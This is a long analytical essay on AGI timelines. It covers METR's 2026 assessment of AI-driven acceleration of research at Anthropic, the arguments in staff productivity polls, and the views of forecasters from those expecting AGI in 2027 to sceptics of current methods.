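The opposing view is that economic effects lag behind ability and may then arrive quickly. Suppose, for example, that a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the job only 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 35% of jobs, and at 99% it completes 90%. An employer would see little benefit for years, until one or two generations of models made the agent good enough to do the whole job. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never notices its own mistakes.

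People who hold this view can also question the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, but an AI that could do an entire remote job could use the same email account, files and software as the person it replaced. Companies would then have much less need to reorganise, though legal liability, customers' distrust and the many jobs that combine desk work with physical work would remain obstacles.

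Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about economic change, so it has limited bearing on the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to be on sale and affordable, but doesn't require many companies to use it. AGI could therefore exist by that definition in 2030 but not transform most industries until 2050. Slow growth in adoption or profits is weak evidence against an early date, because it would be likely whether or not AGI is near. OpenAI's task data are better evidence, because they come from a company where adoption is no longer the main obstacle and people still have to do much of the work.

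Researchers could distinguish the two views more clearly by looking at when effects appear in future economic data. If the bottleneck is how slowly AI spreads, profits should rise first at companies that have spent years reorganising around it, and a new model should make little immediate difference elsewhere. If the bottleneck is AI's ability, a much better model should produce gains within months, even at companies that change only the model they use.

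Freelance work would be a good test of how quickly capable agents affect the economy, because clients can switch to an agent without reorganising anything. If the RLI's automation rate rose to 60% and freelancers in its 23 fields were earning just as much a year later, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, or show that the index leaves out what clients really pay for. A rapid fall in earnings would support the view that effects come quickly once agents are good enough.

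AI companies could also test whether the 80% horizon at work is really growing as slowly as it seems. They could give each new model the same sample of old requests from their researchers, including the vague ones, so that changes in what researchers delegate would not affect the result.

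## How far AI speeds up AI research

AI can speed up AI research long before it reaches AGI, because even unreliable agents can save researchers time that they can spend building better agents. If this effect is large, a forecast that extends past trends in AI progress will put AGI too late, because researchers made most of that progress without much help from AI.

Suppose a milestone needs eight more years of progress at the historical pace. If AI doubles the pace once and has no further effect, the milestone arrives in four years. If the pace doubles again every year, the first year brings two years' worth of progress and the second brings four, so the milestone arrives a quarter of the way through the third. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions some economists' models with an even sharper change, in which automated research compresses many years of progress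 into months.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and build their own successors without any human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, says that the company hasn't reached this point and that it may never come. Forecasters more urgently need to know how much AI already helps with research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

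The most detailed public study of how far AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 5 November report that alarmed many forecasters. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, counts of code changes and staff surveys. thezvi adds that they held about 15 interviews with key employees, and that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

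METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) quote METR's plainer summary that Anthropic gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

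Based on everything METR's staff saw, most of those who worked on its assessment think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the past year, Anthropic would have made about 16 months of progress at the earlier pace if the figure were 1.3, and three years of progress if it were 3.

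Given METR's account of how AI progress works, a large acceleration is surprising. New ideas get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on ever more computing power, so doubling the pace of progress would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster, so AI's own contribution to research is an obvious candidate.

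METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is weak because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it isn't confident in its current view.

### AI's share of the acceleration

Companies also speed up because they hire good people or have good ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 but considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

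If the pace is twice the historical one, the excess is 1, and AI accounts for 80% of it:

pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the figure at 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.72 if it starts from the measured 1.9 instead of the rounded 2. Treating the causes as factors that multiply also gives about 1.7, with AI contributing 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else 2^0.2, or 1.15. The difference between 1.7 and 1.8 hardly matters, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total would put AI's part anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

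The choice of what to compare the current pace with matters more. On the first calculation, without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the historical pace. With AI, it is progressing at twice the historical pace, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be today.

This helps explain why METR's central estimate for October doesn't contradict Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). However, after reviewing both the public version of the report and a private one, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research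 group says*.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

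### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

The size of the acceleration depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic publishes a technical document, called a system card, with each new model. According to thezvi, the card for Opus 5.5, in September, estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7. The 1.7 covers the whole acceleration, while Lifland and colleagues' figure covers AI's part. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

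These estimates are compatible, since they all lie within METR's interval. But a trend based on a few recent models could change again with the next one. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Mythos, without lastingly speeding up. A company can cause such a jump by training one unusually large model, after which progress returns to its old rate. The best evidence against this explanation comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

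The baseline may also be too low. METR's list of limitations, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. For example, the leading companies' scores might rise by 14 points a year while those of a younger company, still building up its staff and computing power, rise by 8. Once the younger company matches their rate, it is growing 1.75 times as fast as before, even though AI research as a whole has not sped up.

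Epoch AI's public index is a reason to take this possibility seriously. It covers all the leading companies, and its best score has risen steadily since late 2024, with no sign that the pace has doubled. But the index doesn't include the unreleased models that raise METR's estimate, and Anthropic may have accelerated before its rivals did.

METR also warns that Anthropic's index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. AI may help most with progress on such tasks, so progress on less clearly defined tasks may not have doubled.

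Other limitations could make METR's estimate too low. Some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further, and growth in the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. Automating more of the research could also speed up progress again. METR's range is wide enough to allow for a good deal of error in either direction.

Outsiders can't check the main evidence. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, this includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. METR could publish the benchmark trend, but its stronger reasons are secret. Even the secret evidence wasn't decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that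 its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the coming weeks. His agreement gives only a little extra support, because he and METR examined the same data.

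Anthropic and METR also both have relevant interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a doubling makes it harder to defend the company against critics who want regulation. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models.

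Later assessments may be easier to check. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval and that Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. The November report came from a separate project with looser rules on redaction.

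### Why staff report far more than a doubling

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of its most capable unreleased model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because few people took part and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

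Other impressive numbers from Anthropic measure narrower things. The company says its engineers now merge eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, but admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains an AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited either number.

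| Figure for Anthropic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 52 times | How much faster a model made one training program run, April 2026 |
| 12 times | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with AI, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2025 |
| 1.9 times | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| 1.7 times | The part of the acceleration due to AI, as Lifland and colleagues calculate it |

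Cotra argues that a 12-fold gain for researchers and a doubling of overall progress fit together. Her argument has three steps.

A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. AI researchers mostly improve the algorithms. Suppose that, before AI helped, computing power and better algorithms each contributed half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates the factor at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

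Researchers also need to test their ideas, and experiments take computing power too. In the simplest model, labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help them more each month just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates a speedup of perhaps ten times, slightly above her range of four to nine. She means that it is as if ten days passed inside the company for every day outside, not that each researcher has become a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way.

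The result depends heavily on the weight the formula gives to labour, so the closeness of ten and 12 is less impressive than it looks. At a weight of 0.5, which Cotra assumes, making the algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much labour. At 0.7 it takes less than four times as much, and at 0.3 about 21 times as much. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. The calculation also takes METR's doubling as given, so it can't confirm the doubling.

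Her argument can also be used against METR's estimate. If AI can double overall progress only by making researchers several times faster, anyone who doubts that they are that much faster should also doubt that AI is the main cause of the doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how demanding such claims are. If AI makes staff four times as productive in the relevant sense, the company would be just as happy to lose AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The Redwood writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level with Mythos. Models have improved since then, but a tenfold gain is a much stronger claim than a fourfold one.

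### What AI does on its own

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Employees who work with AI all day may get a lot done, but they still decide what to do. The staff also reported some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

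Anthropic's own index suggests that Claude's role in the company's AI research is growing fast. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings, so a systematic error in their judgment would distort the index.

The 26% also doesn't measure how important the work was. Suppose ten of a research project's 100 tasks, such as deciding which idea to test at full scale, determine whether the next model is better. Claude could lead 26 of the other 90 and have no part in those ten. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is still hard to dismiss, because a constant bias in the ratings wouldn't produce it.

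OpenAI also announced, on 6 September, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Their direction must matter a lot, because OpenAI's agents still can't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

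Outside the companies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents manage without such direction. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

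Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and an author may judge an agent harshly when it answers her own research question differently. Both models are also older than the ones METR studied at Anthropic. But the agents failed at the same kind of work that people at Anthropic and OpenAI still do: choosing a direction and recognising whether the results are worth anything. Good engineering can speed up research a great deal when people supply that judgement, but a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to supply it as well.

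### How far a surprising report should change a forecast

Few forecasters expected an acceleration this large so soon. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made several forecasts with their model, each using one forecaster's assumptions. Even in the most aggressive forecast, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

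A surprising report can change a forecast a lot, but it can also be wrong, and METR's report is uncertain and mostly hidden. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by at least 1.7 times. She thinks a report like METR's is 60% likely if that is true and 10% likely if it isn't, because METR might misread ambiguous data. This likelihood ratio of 6 raises her estimate from 4% to 20%, and it would raise a colleague's from 25% to 67%.

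The first forecaster should therefore still think METR's estimate is probably too high, unless she decides that her 4% was a mistake. She may have good reason to, because Anthropic had been describing large gains from AI since June, and both of its system cards had reported a marked acceleration. If those statements should already have raised her from 4% to 25%, she can now move to 67%, like her colleague, but the report accounts for only part of the change.

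## Why researchers who see the same evidence disagree on dates

Few forecasters have private information about AI. Most read the same test scores, METR report on Anthropic and figures from OpenAI. Yet their dates for AGI or something close to it range from 2027 to the 2040s, and some think today's methods will never produce it. Part of this spread arises because forecasters define AGI differently, as in the surveys. The rest comes from a few disagreements about how AI research works and what today's models lack.

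### The case for 2027 to 2029

The AI Futures Project argues that AI already speeds up AI research, that this help is growing fast, and that AI will soon be able to do all of the research. To put a date on this, Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to the point at which AI would count as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They also ran their full model of AI progress:

| Method | Date for SAR |
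|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much help each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
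| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the research-taste forecast, the group estimates how well AI now chooses experiments and how quickly its choices are improving. It assumes that progress continues at the recent pace. In a made-up example, AI matches a median researcher today and the best researcher is four steps higher. If AI climbs a step every three months, it catches up in a year. If each step takes six months, it catches up in two years. The real calculation gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

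The second method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. In August Lifland and colleagues explained a version of this method for an Automated Coder, which assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months to target = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

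The current uplift is hard to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April put it at 4. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But even starting from 1.04 moves the date only to spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it almost as much. The November forecast for SAR applies the same idea to research as a whole, so it depends on staff polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

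The group made the automation forecast by extending an Anthropic graph of how much of the company's research AI does at each level of independence. The ECI forecast extends a different pattern, in which each new point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to speed up research more than the last. Davidson's model assumes that better algorithms can keep progress accelerating even without more hardware, and on that assumption superintelligence arrives in about a year.

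The full model also lets faster research feed back into progress. In it, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself at an increasing rate. Nobody knows the right settings for the model, so the group simulates many futures with different settings. In the August simulations, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of futures had AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. For the new forecast, the group kept only the futures that matched its reading of METR's report, and their median date for SAR was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a 1.2-times speedup in May.

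This filter treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. It also gives more weight to futures in which AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September, which is hard to reconcile with the two trials in which human authors rejected the agents' papers. The group hasn't settled what its model got wrong, and its members forecast some time in 2027, not February. The six methods also agree more closely than independent ones would, because most rely on data from Anthropic.

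Paul Christiano reaches similar dates mainly from AI's progress in mathematics. He helped invent the method of training on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of three public lectures, Christiano says there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He adds that no model or set of past cases can turn "high" into a number. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than there were in the previous decade, and that machine learning is a lot like mathematics. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but says AI companies also work much harder at automating it.

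His forecast is shorter than the three years in his lecture might suggest. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" to superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

Two founders of Google DeepMind also give early dates. One of them, Shane Legg, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people can do. He would accept that an agent had reached this level if it passed tests of all those tasks and teams of people with full access to the system couldn't find a weak point in months of searching. He thinks full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would take another three to six years.

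Hassabis and Legg give similar dates for AGI but define it differently. Hassabis expects it in two to three years, and his definition requires the highest levels of human creativity, which makes it much closer to Legg's full AGI. Legg's dates imply that full AGI will arrive between about 2031 and 2034, several years later than Hassabis expects.

### The case for the 2030s and 2040s

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives later dates than his co-authors. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He argues that models are already clever enough for most of these jobs, since they can answer questions in quantum physics, but that they get confused, make things up and lack initiative. He thinks the length of tasks they can manage is growing fast enough to fix this within a few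 years. His later dates allow for obstacles that these weaknesses may be hiding.

In June 2026, Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within the next year and a half, another 25% chance of arriving in the seven years after that, and another 25% in the following eleven. He can therefore think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any single year of the 2030s.

Ege Erdil similarly now gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued for even later dates, giving a median of about 20 years for the automation of all remote work, and noted that most people would still consider this aggressive. His co-founder at Mechanize, Tamay Besiroglu, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talk of an intelligence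 explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines were essential, but so were new kinds of farming, transport, law and finance. Both men expect explosive economic growth eventually, so their dates don't come from a low opinion of AI.

### The case against today's methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Geoffrey Hinton, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system has to learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and then plan by predicting the effects of its actions. On this view, text contains a great deal about how people describe the world, but too little for a model trained mostly on it to learn how the world behaves.

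François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to how people measure intelligence. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a student who learns a card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that plays it better after ten million practice games. High scores in mathematics and coding are therefore weak evidence of how close AGI is, because developers obtain them by having models practise on huge numbers of problems. The definition doesn't imply any particular date, and models have improved quickly even on the games Chollet's foundation built to test this kind of learning.

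Andrej Karpathy's doubts are more practical. In October 2025 he said that AGI was still about a decade away. When Patel asked him about the bottlenecks for coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work," according to a FutureSearch post copied by Longterm Wiki. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the *AI 2027* forecasts and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other contributors did. Karpathy's statement is now a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since.

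Marcus (2026) writes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that we won't see AGI this decade and aren't even close. He takes his reasons from Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" the creativity his definition of AGI requires, and that robots still lacked the physical skill. Marcus prefers that assessment to Hassabis's more recent one. In January Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, but by June he was saying 2030, give or take a year.

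### Who has moved

Several of these people have given forecasts at different times. The older figures for Christiano come from a 2023 interview with Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, and those for Lifland from a post that thezvi quotes:

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | SAR: median about 2030 | SAR: median 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Superintelligence: about a third within a year, without a slowdown |
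| Demis Hassabis | AGI in 5–10 years (January 2026) | AGI in 2–3 years (October 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | All remote work automated: median about 2045 | Full automation: median 2040 |
| Shane Legg | AGI: 50% by 2028 (2011) | Minimal AGI: 50% by 2028 (September 2026) |

Everyone in the table except Legg has moved earlier, but some of these moves are less impressive than they look. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* he was "updating nearer and nearer". But in January 2025 he was already saying three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. He then moved to five to ten years, and by October 2026 had returned to 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI seriously.

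The AI Futures Project changed direction too. In the winter of 2025–26 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The group's new model had just put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. METR's report is about this kind of speed-up, so it undid much of the change. Forecasters should move their dates earlier or later as the evidence changes, but two large moves within a year suggest that the true uncertainty was greater than the group's model allowed.

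Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 has barely changed since 2011. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) traces it to a book by Ray Kurzweil, which convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. ChatGPT can't have inspired a forecast made in 2011, so Legg's view is more independent than most. Such a forecast would normally fall as years pass without AGI. If he had spread the 50% evenly over the 17 years to 2028, about 44 points would have passed by September 2026. Only about 6 of the remaining 56 would fall before the deadline, leaving an 11% chance. He probably put more of the chance on the final years, but he could stay at 50% only if progress had gone well. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he remains "comfortable" with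 the figure and thinks claims that AGI already exists are premature.

### How small disagreements become large ones

An early date for AGI seems to require that faster AI research lead to still faster research and that computing power not run short. AI would also have to acquire research taste, become reliable, learn from experience, and carry its skill at checkable tasks over to other work.

A forecaster who gives each of these five points a 90% chance of being true gets a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five are. Another who gives each a 70% chance gets 17%. They disagree only mildly about each point, but only the first expects AGI soon.

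The calculation is too pessimistic, because the five are connected. An AI that is very good at research might find the missing methods or make better use of limited hardware. That possibility is a large part of the case for 2027, so how much AI could speed up its own development matters more than any other single point.

### Whether faster research feeds on itself

AI can help with research while the research gets harder. For example, if each step of progress makes researchers twice as fast but the next step takes one and a half times as much work, a 12-month step is followed by one of 9 months and then one of less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If the next step takes two and a half times as much work, the steps take 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time.

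Christiano thinks the evidence now favours acceleration. In the interview quoted by thezvi, he says the pace seems to have roughly doubled "even including the effects of diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks". If so, AI's help has recently outweighed the growing difficulty of making further progress. That might not last, because a company can make one large gain by automating its easiest work and then find the rest much harder to automate.

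Some evidence also counts against the doubling. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. OpenAI's November research is a bigger problem for Christiano. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents alone could double the pace, OpenAI should have seen much the same effect.

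Anthropic's agents may be more useful, or its faster progress may come partly from catching up with its rivals, as Naam suggests. Either way, the strongest public evidence for rapid feedback comes from one company that has withheld most of the details, while another company with similar tools reports much less. I. J. Good's idea of an explosion of progress has gained support this year, but only from disputed data that cover a short period.

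Besiroglu's comparison with the Industrial Revolution gives good reasons why clever AI alone wouldn't transform farming or finance, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. An AI company could still automate its own research while the rest of the economy changed slowly, because the company doesn't need new laws or railways to train its next model.

A delay also limits the loop's speed, because a better algorithm helps only after developers have used it to train a new AI model. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its results.

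### Whether AI can learn research taste

thezvi describes research taste as the main limit in the AI Futures Project's argument, because companies still need people for their better ideas. Cheap labour can't easily replace it. If a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, a researcher whose ideas work one time in ten will make ten discoveries, while one whose ideas work one time in 50 will make two. A million AI researchers with poor taste would only produce a longer list of experiments that the company couldn't run.

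People who expect AI to acquire research taste soon can point out that machine learning gives clear feedback. A change to a training method either lowers the model's error or doesn't, and researchers can test many changes on small models with little compute. An AI could practise on thousands of these tests, as current models have practised on mathematics.

The usual reply is that small tests can mislead. Some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and a company trains too few large models each year to give an AI much practice. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that improvement may be harder for AI at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because there are fewer examples to learn from. For example, thousands of people have written about how to fix a common bug, but very few have chosen the main idea behind a leading model.

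The results so far don't strongly favour either side. Alpöge chose the approach for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and agents did badly when they worked on open research questions without direction. But those agents used older models, and unless staff supplied an approach for every one of its October problems, OpenAI's unreleased model must have chosen its own for at least some of them. Even so, choosing how to prove a stated theorem is easier than deciding which question is worth a year's work.

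### Whether learning and reliability need a new method

According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said in April that AI still needs to learn continually from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. Marcus largely agrees with him about what AI lacks, but they disagree about how long it will take to fix.

The pessimistic argument is that developers have spent years making models larger and training them better, yet the models still don't permanently learn from the work they do. If fixing this requires a new idea, more spending won't necessarily bring it sooner, and it could come next year or in 2050. Alexander takes this risk seriously and worries that makeshift notes won't make up for the lack of a real memory.

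One answer is that an agent that writes down what it learns, searches its notes and gets a newly trained model every few months may learn less smoothly than a person but still do the job. A more ambitious answer is that AI doesn't need to learn like a person to do most AI research, and an automated researcher could then look for the missing learning method. But research projects also last for months, and researchers learn which results to trust as they go.

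Reliability is easier to quantify. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars, warns of a "march of nines", in which raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. A good demonstration can therefore come many years before a dependable product.

METR's tests suggest that AI is adding nines of reliability quickly. If a model makes serious errors at a constant rate, doubling its time horizon means halving that rate. The 50% horizon grew from 40 minutes for o1 to 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which implies a 26-fold fall in errors, or about one and a half nines, in 16 months. But METR's tasks are tidy. At work inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time has hardly changed, which fits Karpathy's warning better than METR's results do.

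### Whether computing power, electricity and money run short

Better models have so far come with enormous growth in spending, which can't last. A company that spends $100 billion a year and multiplies its spending by two and a half every year would pass $1 trillion in about two and a half years and the size of the American economy in just over six. Electricity may run short sooner. The largest AI data centres already draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

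The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his argument is that a recent source of progress was unusually cheap at first and won't be that cheap again. That source is training models to reason, which began as a small part of the total cost. If it takes up 1% of a company's training budget, doing ten times as much of it adds only 9% to the bill. Once it takes up half, doing ten times as much makes the bill five and a half times as large.

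In his second lecture, Christiano accepted that the current pace can't continue indefinitely. But he sees no evidence that it will slow within the next four years, and BetaKit quotes him calling another ten years of progress before any slowdown "reasonably likely". Better algorithms could also make up for some of a slowdown in hardware growth. On the simplest version of Cotra's calculation, hardware and algorithms each provided half of past progress, and algorithms are now improving three times as fast as before. If hardware stopped growing, overall progress would slow from twice the historical rate to one and a half times. It would probably slow further after that, because researchers need more and more computing power for experiments.

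No shortage has clearly slowed the leading companies yet. The first sign of one may be in revenue, which pays for much of the hardware. In Christiano's podcast interview, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A shortage around 2028 would explain why forecasters such as Alexander and Erdil put much of their probability on the next few years and spread the rest over decades. If spending levels off before AI has automated research, progress will have lost one of its main causes.

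### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Christiano's comparison between mathematics and machine learning depends on AI doing well at work that is harder to check. Naam has reason to doubt that it will, because AI's success rates on real work at OpenAI and Google are much lower.

Alexander accepts that AI lacks some abilities that tests rarely measure, such as awareness of its own situation. He thinks these abilities are improving about as fast as test scores, though he calls this a subjective impression. No public data can confirm it, because nobody measures these abilities well.

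The gap matters less for a SAR than for AGI, because a SAR only has to be good at AI research. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will also arrive before 2028, because they expect a SAR to build the broader system quickly. Someone who thinks that legal judgement takes years of experience with real cases could accept their date for a SAR and still expect TED-AI much later.

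### Pauses and slowdowns

All of these dates also depend on whether anyone deliberately slows AI down. Christiano assumes that nobody will, as do Lifland and colleagues, but they all want someone to. The AI Futures Project calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now. Legg has called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the release of leading models "worth considering".

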